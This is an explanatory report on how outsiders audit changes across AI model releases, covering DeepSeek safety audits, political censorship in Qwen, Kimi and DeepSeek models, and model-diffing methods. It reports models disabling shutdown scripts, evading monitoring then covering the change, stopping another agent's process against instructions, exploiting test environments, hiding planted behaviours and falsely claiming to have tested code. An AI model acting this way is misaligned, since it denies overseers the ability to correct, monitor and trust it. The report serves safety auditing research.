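A single overall score can hide a change in one behaviour. Across the 24 models, scores on most behaviours rose and fell together, and one common factor explained 60% of the variation. Self-preservation, which covers how a model responds to shutdown or modification, was almost unrelated to that factor, so a new release could score higher on average while accepting shutdown less readily. The common factor also correlated at 0.72 with general capability among the 19 models with a measure of it, so some of a newer model's higher score may come from greater capability.

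Some of the scenarios are already too easy to show improvement. For instance, every model scored at least 4.4 out of 5 on the behaviour the study calls evaluation awareness. A developer may also train the next release on a public suite, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain it. New scenarios that test the same behaviours would help check for this.

Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations, and the people's average scores matched the judge's fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84. But the people and the judge rarely agreed on which specific faults a conversation contained. An auditor can put some trust in a change in the scores, though they should read the transcripts before explaining what changed.

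### Concordia AI's audit of DeepSeek V4-Pro

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test the August version of V4-Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no power to change or block the findings.

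The researchers ran the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails. They compared it with the April version and with three competitors: Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests included standard benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards. Concordia also checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into the training data. It searched the logs for signs that the model had recognised a test, refused a capability task or found an unintended way to solve one.

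Much of the audit measures the model's capabilities rather than its alignment. The August version can help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beats human baselines on some biology benchmarks and may help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It knows a lot of chemistry but isn't the strongest of the tested models. It has limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over a long period. In all five areas, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models.

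Concordia found that safety had "improved substantially" since April, but the audit's public summary doesn't give rates for the two versions. The results on manipulation show why capability and alignment need separate measurements. The August version is worse than April's at covert manipulation, in that its attempts are easier to spot. It also became much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though it still avoids this clearly less than the other models. A developer might want both changes, but the first is a loss of skill, and only the second, a change in disposition, suggests better alignment.

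In the most striking result on loss of control, the August version rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. A gap this wide is easy to detect. Even 50 runs in each condition would give an interval of roughly 12 to 44 points for the difference. But both conditions used the same release, so the gap measures the effect of the guardrails and isn't evidence of progress since April. The 40% figure is more relevant to anyone who downloads V4-Pro and runs it without guardrails.

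The same is true of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) notes that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4-Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

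Concordia also advises caution about some of its results. The model often recognised that it was being tested, particularly on the Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance benchmarks, and may behave differently outside tests. On some tasks it tended to search for the answer or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, although Concordia found few outright shortcuts.

### What Concordia gave up by using an API

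Testing through an API is cheaper than running such a large model, and it lets an auditor test the guardrails that customers use. But V4-Pro's weights are public, and Concordia could have learned more by running them on its own machines.

With local copies of both versions, the researchers could have checked the hashes, made sure that no hidden filter remained when the guardrails were off, and let other people repeat the comparison on exactly the same files. They could also have tested how easily fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, and looked at its activations for signs that recognising a test changed its behaviour. The name deepseek-v4-pro now leads to the August weights, so anyone who wants to rerun the April version through an API needs another route, such as a third-party host they would have to trust.

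An organisation with enough money can practically run V4 independently. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran it on rented NVIDIA chips for its own evaluation. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, to rule out errors in its setup.

Confirming a model's benchmark score is a sensible check, but it reveals little about alignment. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced the model behind one of the hosting company's endpoints with a copy that someone had modified to stop refusing requests. The copy answered customers for just over two days. Its GPQA Diamond score was unaffected, but it refused only 1 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 98 for the original. An auditor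 who tested V4.1-Flash through that endpoint could have confirmed its science score and still wrongly reported a collapse in DeepSeek's safety training.

### The October 2026 tests of V4.1-Flash

A month before Concordia's audit, news reports described independent safety tests of DeepSeek's "latest AI model". Fangcun AI ran those tests on the October version of V4.1-Flash, a different model from the one Concordia audited. Fangcun is also based in Beijing and says its core members come from Tsinghua University. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access.

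Fangcun ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public API. The model it tested did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including scenarios about blackmail, dangerous tools and explicit instructions to allow shutdown. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in the shutdown tests the model answered maths questions on a simulated Linux computer, where it could edit the script that would end its session. It disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when it was only warned that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when it was explicitly told to allow shutdown.

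The drop from 39% to 2% came from a change in the instructions, with no change in the weights. This is a strong reason to keep prompts identical, word for word, across releases. An auditor who tested one release with the warning and the next with the explicit instruction would see a large improvement even if their weights were identical.

Fangcun's 39% and Concordia's 40% also can't show whether DeepSeek made progress on shutdown between August and October, because the figures come from different models and the two groups ran their tests separately. To find out whether V4.1-Flash resists shutdown less than V4-Pro does, someone would have to run both models through the same test.

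Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek didn't release this version until 17 October. Since the group used only the public API, it can't have tested the October weights in the first 13 days. It may have spent those days testing earlier DeepSeek models or competitors for comparison, which would be reasonable. But anyone reusing the results has to know which version produced each one.

In one long task, according to Blanco, the model changed a setting to avoid monitoring and then changed it back. A judge that looked only at the final state of the computer would have found nothing wrong, which is why the judge needs a full record of what a model does. In another long task, the model stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

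Like Concordia, Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. InternetUA's *Недоліки відкритості* (2026) reports that Fangcun also recommended testing intermediate updates as carefully as major releases, because small changes to a model can noticeably affect its behaviour. V4.1-Flash is an example, since DeepSeek replaced its weights after only five weeks.

### What repeated API tests can separate

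Some changes happen without an announced release, and outsiders can catch them only by repeating their tests. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built an automated system for this in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. It asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and records which pages they refuse. The researchers saved one revision of each page so that later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results. DeepSeek's model receives every page in both English and Chinese.

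Average refusal rates in September 2025 were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%, which is unsurprising for encyclopedia articles. The system confirmed that GPT-5 refuses less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had announced. It also detected unannounced changes. GPT-4.1's refusals of pages related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues point to political events at about the same time, but don't claim to know the cause and treat the findings as leads for further investigation.

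Repeated testing of this kind can show that a service began treating the same text differently, but only roughly when, because each round of questions takes about ten days. If a provider updates its model during a round, the results mix answers from two versions. The system used the name deepseek-chat, which DeepSeek repeatedly reassigned to newer models.

Even with fixed pages, the measurement can become inconsistent. The researchers identify refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't comply with", which they collected from each model's first round of answers. If a later version declines in new words, the search may miss it and record a false drop in refusals. In GPT-4.1's first round, 103 of its 166 refusals cited the text's length, although the requests were within OpenAI's limits. From 15 August the researchers shortened these pages and retried them. The retries can only lower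 the refusal count, so they can't explain the rise for Israel, but they make totals from before and after that date harder to compare.

Separating the model from the filters around it is harder. DeepSeek refuses some requests with an error code and the message "Content Exists Risk". Its refusals of Chinese prompts came as error codes, but it sometimes refused English prompts with an apology in ordinary language. An error code suggests that a filter blocked the request, because a model produces only text. An apology could come from the model or from a filter that substitutes a standard reply.

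For DeepSeek's models, outsiders can also run the same pages on the published weights. If the API refuses to repeat a page that the downloaded model repeats under the same prompt and settings, the refusal probably comes from something DeepSeek added around the model. If the downloaded model refuses too, training is the likelier explanation, and the auditor can check whether the previous release also refused. Only OpenAI can make that comparison for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

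## Political censorship across DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi releases

Political censorship in Chinese models is one of the best-documented cases of outsiders tracking a tendency from release to release. Companies in China must follow content rules, some of them political, so auditors know in advance to ask about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and the status of Taiwan. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have each released several open-weight models, so auditors can ask them all the same questions.

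A model can censor by refusing to answer, or by giving a slanted answer that engages with the question but pushes an approved narrative. In an example Albergotti describes, researchers asked a DeepSeek model about detention camps for Uyghurs. It claimed there was no evidence that the camps existed, whereas a model distilled from it said the evidence showed they did. A program that looks for refusal phrases such as "I can't comply with" would count DeepSeek's reply as an ordinary answer.

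### CAISI's count of talking points

CAISI, the US government centre that also evaluated V4-Pro, measures slant with a "CCP alignment score". It asks a model questions on sensitive subjects and checks each answer against talking points of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The score is the average share of those talking points that the model agrees with:

$$\text{score}=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_i}{m_i}$$

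Here $N$ is the number of questions, $m_i$ is the number of talking points that go with question $i$, and $a_i$ is the number the answer agrees with. An answer that agrees with two out of five scores 40%. A model could score 26% by agreeing with about a quarter of the talking points every time, or with all of them on about a quarter of the questions and none on the rest, so the score is not the percentage of answers the model censors. A bare refusal agrees with none of the talking points, so a model that refused every question would seem to score zero under this definition.

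In September 2025, CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models it tested. The announcement quoted the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That political interest is a good reason to seek confirmation from people with less at stake.

Three months later CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so an audit in English alone would have missed most of the agreement. Its Chinese score was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

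CAISI added questions and talking points after September, and it warns against comparing the two reports' scores directly. It reran R1 and R1-0528 on the larger set, so readers can compare their new scores with Kimi's, but the December chart doesn't include V3.1.

CAISI's ranking implies that censorship increased between R1 and its May 2025 update, R1-0528. *China's Global AI Firewall* (China Media Project, 2025) cites separate evidence for this from SpeechMap, a non-profit that tests models on a different set of politically sensitive questions. SpeechMap found that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release up to that point and consistently answered with standard government wording.

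The results can also depend on which copy of a model an auditor tests. For *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues put the same questions to Kimi K2 Thinking on Hugging Face, without web access, and on Moonshot's international chat site, where the model can search the web. The Hugging Face version kept close to government narratives on subjects including Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The chat site gave balanced answers to some of these questions, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch, but on others it began to answer, then stopped and displayed a refusal. Testing only the site would therefore have shown more refusals and less slant than testing the weights. The researchers asked each question only three times, so the finding is qualitative, but the difference is what one would expect if the site adds a filter and a search tool to the model.

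CAISI's more recent evaluations contain little about censorship. Its report on V4-Pro covers capabilities and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards but gives no score for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points, and a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute concentrated on cyber capabilities. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the CCP, wrote to the commerce secretary asking why CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship. The government's AI plan calls for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", although it calls for publication only "as appropriate".

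CAISI could have put the December questions to V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 with little extra work, because it already had both models on its own servers. Concordia AI's audit of V4-Pro didn't cover political censorship either, so neither organisation's published work shows whether V4-Pro's political answers changed between April and August.

### Fewer refusals, more slant in Qwen

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, measured refusals and slant separately in nine small open-weight models from five developers. Frank paired each of 32 questions about China with a question of the same form about another place. For example, a question about Tiananmen Square was paired with one about Kent State, the American university where National Guard soldiers shot students in 1970. The pairs help distinguish a model that avoids any talk of state violence from one that protects the Chinese government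 in particular. Frank also wrote 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model scored the slant of each answer from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (pure party talking points that deny established facts). These scores exclude refusals, which Frank counted separately. The results for the 16 Chinese questions show how the Qwen models changed.

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average slant (1–5) |
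|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6.2%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The newest models answered every question but received the maximum slant score, so someone who counted only refusals would have wrongly concluded that Qwen became much more open between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. All the models scored about 1 on the questions about other countries.

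Refusal counts can also misrank different companies' models. GLM-4-9B, from China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), refused 3 of the 16 questions but answered the others almost neutrally, with an average slant of 1.08. On refusals alone, it would look more censored than Qwen3.5, but a user who wanted to know what happened in 1989 would do far better with GLM-4. If it refused, they would at least know to look elsewhere.

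Refusals in the table rose before they fell. Colville and colleagues noticed the same rise when they compared Qwen2.5 with a larger Qwen3 model. Qwen3, often using the language of official statements, refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, and in English it aggressively defended the Chinese government's actions in Xinjiang.

The slant scores were high from the start, and part of their increase may come from Frank averaging only the questions each model answered. Qwen3-8B's 12 answers averaged 4.83. If it had also answered the four questions it refused, and scored 5 on each, its average would have been about 4.88 without any change in the other answers. So the evidence that Qwen3.5 slants its answers heavily is stronger than the evidence that it slants them more than Qwen3 did.

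### How far to trust Frank's numbers

Sixteen questions is a very small sample. Refusals fell from four to none because four questions switched from refusal to answer and none switched the other way. If switches in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Chance is a less likely explanation given that neither Qwen3.5 model refused. However, two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short censorship scripts, which Gemini also labelled as similar to refusals, so a stricter count would give that model two refusals.

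Frank's work shows that small tests can mislead. Frank screened 46 models, comparing how often each one censored questions about China with how often it censored matched questions about non-Chinese subjects. With eight pairs of questions, Kimi K2 appeared to censor the China questions 88 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek's V3-0324 75 points more often. With 32 pairs, those gaps fell to 9 and −3 points. The smaller test erred in the other direction for Baidu's ERNIE, whose gap rose from −50 to 74 points.

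A single changed answer moves a model's rate by 12.5 points in a test with eight questions, and by more than 6 points in the Qwen comparison, which had 16. Eight of the 46 models returned too many errors to use, and only four of the other 38 had a gap above 20 points in the larger test. One of those four was Amazon's Nova, so a large gap doesn't by itself show that a model has Chinese origins.

The AI judge, Gemini, is another source of uncertainty. Frank compared its labels with a human reader's on 96 answers from models with altered activations. Gemini labelled 43 as evasion that favoured the party, and the human agreed on only 14 of those. Most of the others were incomplete or vague rather than evasive. If Gemini also mistakes vagueness for slant in answers from models without altered activations, the scores in the table may be too high.

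This problem is unlikely to explain the whole result. The same judge scored answers about Western subjects at about 1, so it doesn't rate every answer as slanted. Human reviewers also classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers as propaganda, and none of GLM-4's. But Frank hadn't checked Qwen3.5's maximum score of 5.00 against human labels, and advises using the scores to rank models rather than as exact measurements.

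Frank also removed the activation pattern associated with politically sensitive subjects from four of the models. All four stopped refusing, and three then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. This suggests that training had changed how they used their knowledge without erasing it.

### The same shift in models that read images

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), a much larger study, found a similar shift. The researchers tested nine models that accept images as well as text. They asked each model, in Chinese and English, to describe 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet and the Hong Kong protests. They also distorted some images, and asked about some subjects by name without showing a picture. Each model gave 2,412 answers.

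Four of the nine models were successive Qwen releases. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it advanced the Chinese government's narrative. One slanted answer described a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a "military parade".

| Model | Refusals | Slanted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
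| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Yang and colleagues describe this as a move from refusal to reframing. That fits the step from the first generation to the second, when refusals fell by 3.6 points and slanted answers rose by 2.4. It fits the later steps less well. From the first generation to the last, slanted answers rose by about 28 points. Even if every question Qwen2-VL refused had later received a slanted answer, this would account for only 9 of those points. Most of the increase must therefore come from questions the oldest model had answered without detectable slant. The disposition seems to have strengthened as well as changed form.

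The study also found that a simple search for refusal phrases caught 73% of the explicit refusals but only 4.6% of the slanted answers. An auditor using this method on the four Qwen releases would have recorded a modest improvement.

The models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When the researchers named a person or event in text, the models slanted 36.5% of their answers and refused 25%. When they showed a picture of the same subject and asked for a description, those figures fell to 9.8% and 1.4%. Prompting in Chinese also raised the share of slanted answers in all nine models, from 5.9% to 16.0% overall. A consistent test across releases therefore requires the same language and the same use of pictures.

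Opus seems to have missed slant rather than exaggerated it, unlike Gemini in Frank's study. Three human experts labelled 200 of the answers. When Opus labelled an answer slanted, most of the experts agreed 86% of the time, but Opus identified only 44% of the answers that the majority considered slanted. The true rates may therefore be higher than those in the table. However, any two experts gave the same verdict on slant only 65% of the time.

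### Reasoning that doesn't reach the answer

Models such as DeepSeek's R1 write out their reasoning before they answer, so auditors can compare the two. In June 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara did this in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, using 646 politically sensitive prompts to test DeepSeek's model. The model often included sensitive material in its reasoning but left it out of the answer or reworded it. The answers tended to omit references to government accountability, transparency and civic mobilisation, among other things, and sometimes added language that matched state propaganda.

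Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer can expose suppression in an answer that looks complete. It also shows that the model could produce the missing information, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the omission. The gap between reasoning and answer is also useful to measure across successive releases, but a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean less censorship. The new release might include more of its reasoning in the answer, or its reasoning might be slanted too. An auditor would need to check both texts against the historical record to tell which had happened. The method can't be used on a model whose reasoning is hidden or turned off, as Qwen3.5-9B's was in the image study.

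### Other explanations for the trend

Four generations are too few to establish a trend from their order alone. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, and the rates rise at every step in one of them and fall at every step in another. A steady sequence would appear by chance about 8% of the time, which matches the p-value of 0.083 that Yang and colleagues report. No result from four generations could pass the usual 5% threshold on such a test. The difference between 4.8% and 33% is far too large to be sampling noise, but it doesn't establish that the next Qwen release will continue the pattern or that other companies' models follow it. Frank traced the shift through releases from a single company, as did Yang and colleagues, and both studies tested Qwen3.5-9B.

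The models also differ in more than their political training. Across the four in the image study, size grew from 7 to 9 billion weights and the median answer length rose from about 200 characters to about 800. Qwen3.5-9B also has a new architecture. A longer answer has more room for a slanted phrase, and the judge could mark an answer as slanted even if it also contained accurate facts.

Newer models may also be better at recognising what a photograph shows. A model that fails to identify a detention centre is unlikely to call it a "training center", so better recognition could increase slant even if the model's tendency to slant its answers hasn't changed. Comparing the generations only on questions that named the subject in text would help rule this out. Image recognition can't explain Frank's results, because those questions were all in text.

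Training text probably accounts for some of the slant. The two non-Chinese models in the image study, from Mistral and Meta, gave slanted answers 1.6% of the time in English and 6.4% in Chinese. Neither company has an obvious reason to train its models to defend Beijing, so their slant may come from Chinese-language sources. But the Chinese models gave slanted answers in Chinese much more often, 18.7% of the time, and the gap was widest on the most sensitive subjects. This suggests something more deliberate, although the study can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

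Regulation may also explain the drop in refusals. China's security requirements for generative AI services, written by the standards committee TC260, let a model refuse at most 5% of the test questions it is supposed to answer. A developer that has to keep refusals low and answers politically acceptable has a reason to train approved answers into the model. The company may be trying to meet both requirements rather than to make its censorship harder to see, though users would get the same slanted answers in either case.

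Some recent Chinese models criticise the government. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, then listed documented abuses. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, whereas Yang and colleagues don't count an accurate statement merely because the government would say the same. Because auditors use different definitions, their scores can't safely be combined into a single trend.

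Auditors can avoid being misled by a switch from refusals to slant if they count balanced answers instead of refusals. The German company Aleph Alpha did this in September 2026 with 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. A new release that replaced every refusal with official doctrine would get the same score as the old one.

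## Searching model answers for unexpected differences

Auditors could track political censorship through successive Qwen releases because they already knew to ask about Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang. A fixed set of questions can't reveal a change that nobody thought to ask about. If a new release began telling users that it had tested code it never ran, its scores on a suite covering refusals, political slant and shutdown could stay the same.

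Model diffing means comparing two models to find how they differ without deciding in advance what to look for. In the simplest kind, which needs only text, an auditor gives both models the same prompts and asks a third model to propose how their answers differ.

### From paired answers to a confirmed rate

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for finding unexpected differences between models' answers. As an invented example, suppose an auditor is comparing the April and August versions of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and the difference to be found is the false claims about tested code.

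The auditor first collects answers from both versions to the same 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to avoid favouring any particular behaviour. In the example, one prompt asks for a script that renames holiday photos by date, and both versions write a good one. April's answer ends with advice to try the script on a copy of the folder, since nobody has run it yet. August's answer ends with "I tested this on a sample folder and it works", although neither version could run code.

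Next, another model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the study) compares each pair of answers and lists the differences. For the photo script, the list might include that B contains a claim to have tested the code and that A has more explanation. A thousand prompts produce many such notes, often with the same point in different words. A program replaces the labels A and B with a placeholder, so that "A is longer" and "B is longer" count as the same topic. It then converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups nearby notes. One group could contain 48 notes about claims to have run, tested or double-checked something.

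Gemini sums up each group of notes as one hypothesis, and the program assigns that hypothesis to whichever version most of the notes named. If that majority is below 65%, the program drops the group. Here 41 of the 48 notes (85%) name August, so the hypothesis is that August more often claims to have checked things it couldn't have checked.

At this point the hypothesis has only been compared with the answers that suggested it. A judge model goes back over those answers and throws out hypotheses they don't support, then tests the rest on 500 fresh prompts. The judge sees the two answers in random order, doesn't know which version the hypothesis points to, and replies "first", "second" or "neither". If $C$ is the number of pairs in which it picks the predicted version, $W$ the number in which it picks the other one, and $n$ the total number of pairs, then:

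$$\text{frequency}=\frac{C+W}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{C+W}$$

Suppose the judge finds such claims in 30 of the 500 pairs and picks August in 27 of them. The frequency is 6% and the accuracy is 90%. A judge guessing at random would do this well about four times in a million, so chance is a poor explanation even if the auditor checks dozens of hypotheses.

The auditor still doesn't have a rate for either version, because the judge only picks the answer that shows the behaviour more. So the auditor writes 400 new coding requests, runs both versions on them, labels every answer separately and reads a sample by hand. The April version makes the false claim in 12 answers (3%) and the August version in 52 (13%). The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 6 to 14 percentage points. Other people can check this result, and the auditor can add the 400 requests to the fixed tests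 for the next release.

### Results on real and altered models

Kempf and colleagues report frequency and accuracy separately because an earlier measure, $(C-W)/n$, combines them into one number. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.10, but so does one that appears in every pair and points to the right model 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers also had three AI models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness (how much the difference would matter if true) and for abstraction (1 for a punctuation habit, 5 for a broad tendency).

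They compared this procedure with one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as table formatting. The method feeds both models' answers to a third "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's. Like the first procedure, it therefore needs only the models' text, not access to their internals.

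One test used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Another compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. The table shows some of the hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Text comparison | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
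| Altered Qwen uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | Sparse autoencoder | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Gemini preview uses tables to organise information | Text comparison | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini preview uses more of the characters that draw tables | Sparse autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 1.33 |

Both methods found the harmful advice, though the text comparison described it more plainly. The 100% accuracy comes from only 17 pairs, so the true figure could be as low as about 80%. Only the text comparison showed that the altered Qwen's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The researchers confirmed the finding about tables by counting them directly, and found that 0.7% of the stable version's answers contained one, against 13.9% of the preview's.

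The two Gemini versions are a more realistic test for auditing successive releases than the fine-tuned models, and both methods were less accurate on them. Average accuracy was above 87% for both methods on the fine-tuned models, but on the Gemini versions it was 63% for the text comparison and 72% for the sparse autoencoder. An auditor should therefore expect to discard many weak hypotheses about an ordinary update.

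The interest ratings look like a bad way to decide which statements to keep. The three raters gave the plain statement about harmful advice 2.67 out of 5 and the muddled one about connecting words 4.33. An auditor who read only the highest-rated statements could miss the clearest description of the problem.

### Guarding against differences that aren't there

A model asked to find differences will usually offer some, so Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, test each hypothesized difference on fresh prompts. A judge sees one answer at a time and scores how well it fits the hypothesis's description of each model. The hypothesis passes only if these scores separate the two models after a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 5%.

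To test the method, researchers gave a Gemini model 36 different personalities through hidden instructions and compared each with the unaltered model four times. In each of the 144 runs, at least one hypothesis described the planted personality, even though the researchers left out the prompts written for that personality.

They also examined a Llama 3 model after editing ten facts directly in its weights. A standard yes-or-no personality test, which scores only the first word of each answer, showed almost no change. In free text, however, the edited model often brought up Belarus, Albania and the USSR when they were irrelevant and described entertainers as politicians, probably because one of the edits concerned Albania's capital. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception, a change that alignment audits are meant to detect but that the personality test missed.

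The results for a third model, trained to forget Harry Potter, depended heavily on the prompts. None of 135 hypotheses passed with prompts about values and personality, but about 10 of 50 passed with unfinished sentences about people and groups, mostly because the model left blanks or got facts wrong. An auditor who used only the first set would have reported no side effects. Generating and checking a hypothesis cost about $0.09, so trying several sets of prompts is affordable, although running a model as large as V4-Pro would add considerably to the cost.

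### Agents that choose their own prompts

A search that uses a fixed list of prompts can't follow up on a clue. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an agent that can. It starts from an ordinary request, such as one for a haiku about a rainy Monday, and then writes its own prompts for both models over up to ten turns, collecting up to five answers per prompt from each. It is told to assume that the models are identical, look for cases that contradict its own hypothesis, and report no difference if the evidence is weak. The researchers ran it from 50 starting prompts.

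When both models were the same, the agent seldom reported a difference. To test whether it could find real ones, the researchers planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions, such as replying in French to any prompt under 30 words. The agent often found the planted difference in full or in part. In the French case, it reported that the switch happened at around 175 characters, which is roughly 30 words. It was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it, which is a weakness for safety work, where the condition can matter as much as the behaviour. It also had trouble with conditions it was unlikely to encounter by chance. None of the starting prompts contained a spelling mistake, and in one run where misspelt prompts triggered British spelling, the agent reported an unrelated difference in how the models identified themselves.

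Comparing two models helped most with subtle changes. In one test, the researchers changed the altered model's Python indentation so that one model used two spaces and the other four. Either width looks normal on its own, so an agent that saw only the altered model missed the change and instead reported the model's tendency to name dogs and cats Barnaby. The agent that saw both models noticed the indentation but did not notice that it depended on the prompt mentioning an animal.

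*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how hard it is to find hidden behaviours without a second model for comparison. It tested an agent on 56 models trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. When the agent could only chat with a model, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best result was 58.0%, with a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. The agent had ten guesses and needed only one to be right, which raises these rates, but it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have overtaken, which lowers them.

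Google DeepMind's agent found some safety-relevant differences between real Gemini releases. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that 2.0 Flash-Lite refused every time. The researchers spot-checked these findings but gave no rates, so an auditor would still need to do a count for each one, like the count in the invented example.

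### Measuring one provider against others

Sometimes the suspicion is about a subject, and there is no agreed correct answer to compare with. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, measure how far one provider's answers depart from those of a reference set of other models. They convert every answer into an embedding and average the distance between model $j$ and the other $K-1$ models over $N$ questions:

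$$D_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq j} d\big(e_i^{(j)},e_i^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $e_i^{(j)}$ is the embedding of model $j$'s answer to question $i$, and $d$ is the cosine distance, which is small when two answers are similar. The score is meaningful only when compared with other models' scores.

On 100 sensitive questions about China, DeepSeek-R1 on the company's own website scored 0.0561, while the reference models averaged 0.0227. On 100 sensitive questions about the United States, the scores were close (0.0296 against 0.0278), so a general difference in writing style doesn't explain the China result. Amazon's hosted copy of R1 didn't stand out on China. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's website adds a filter or instructions around the model, as Moonshot's chat site seemed to do with Kimi. R1's weights may still be slanted. CAISI found that R1 repeated party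 narratives, and a model can do that on some questions while its average distance from other models stays ordinary.

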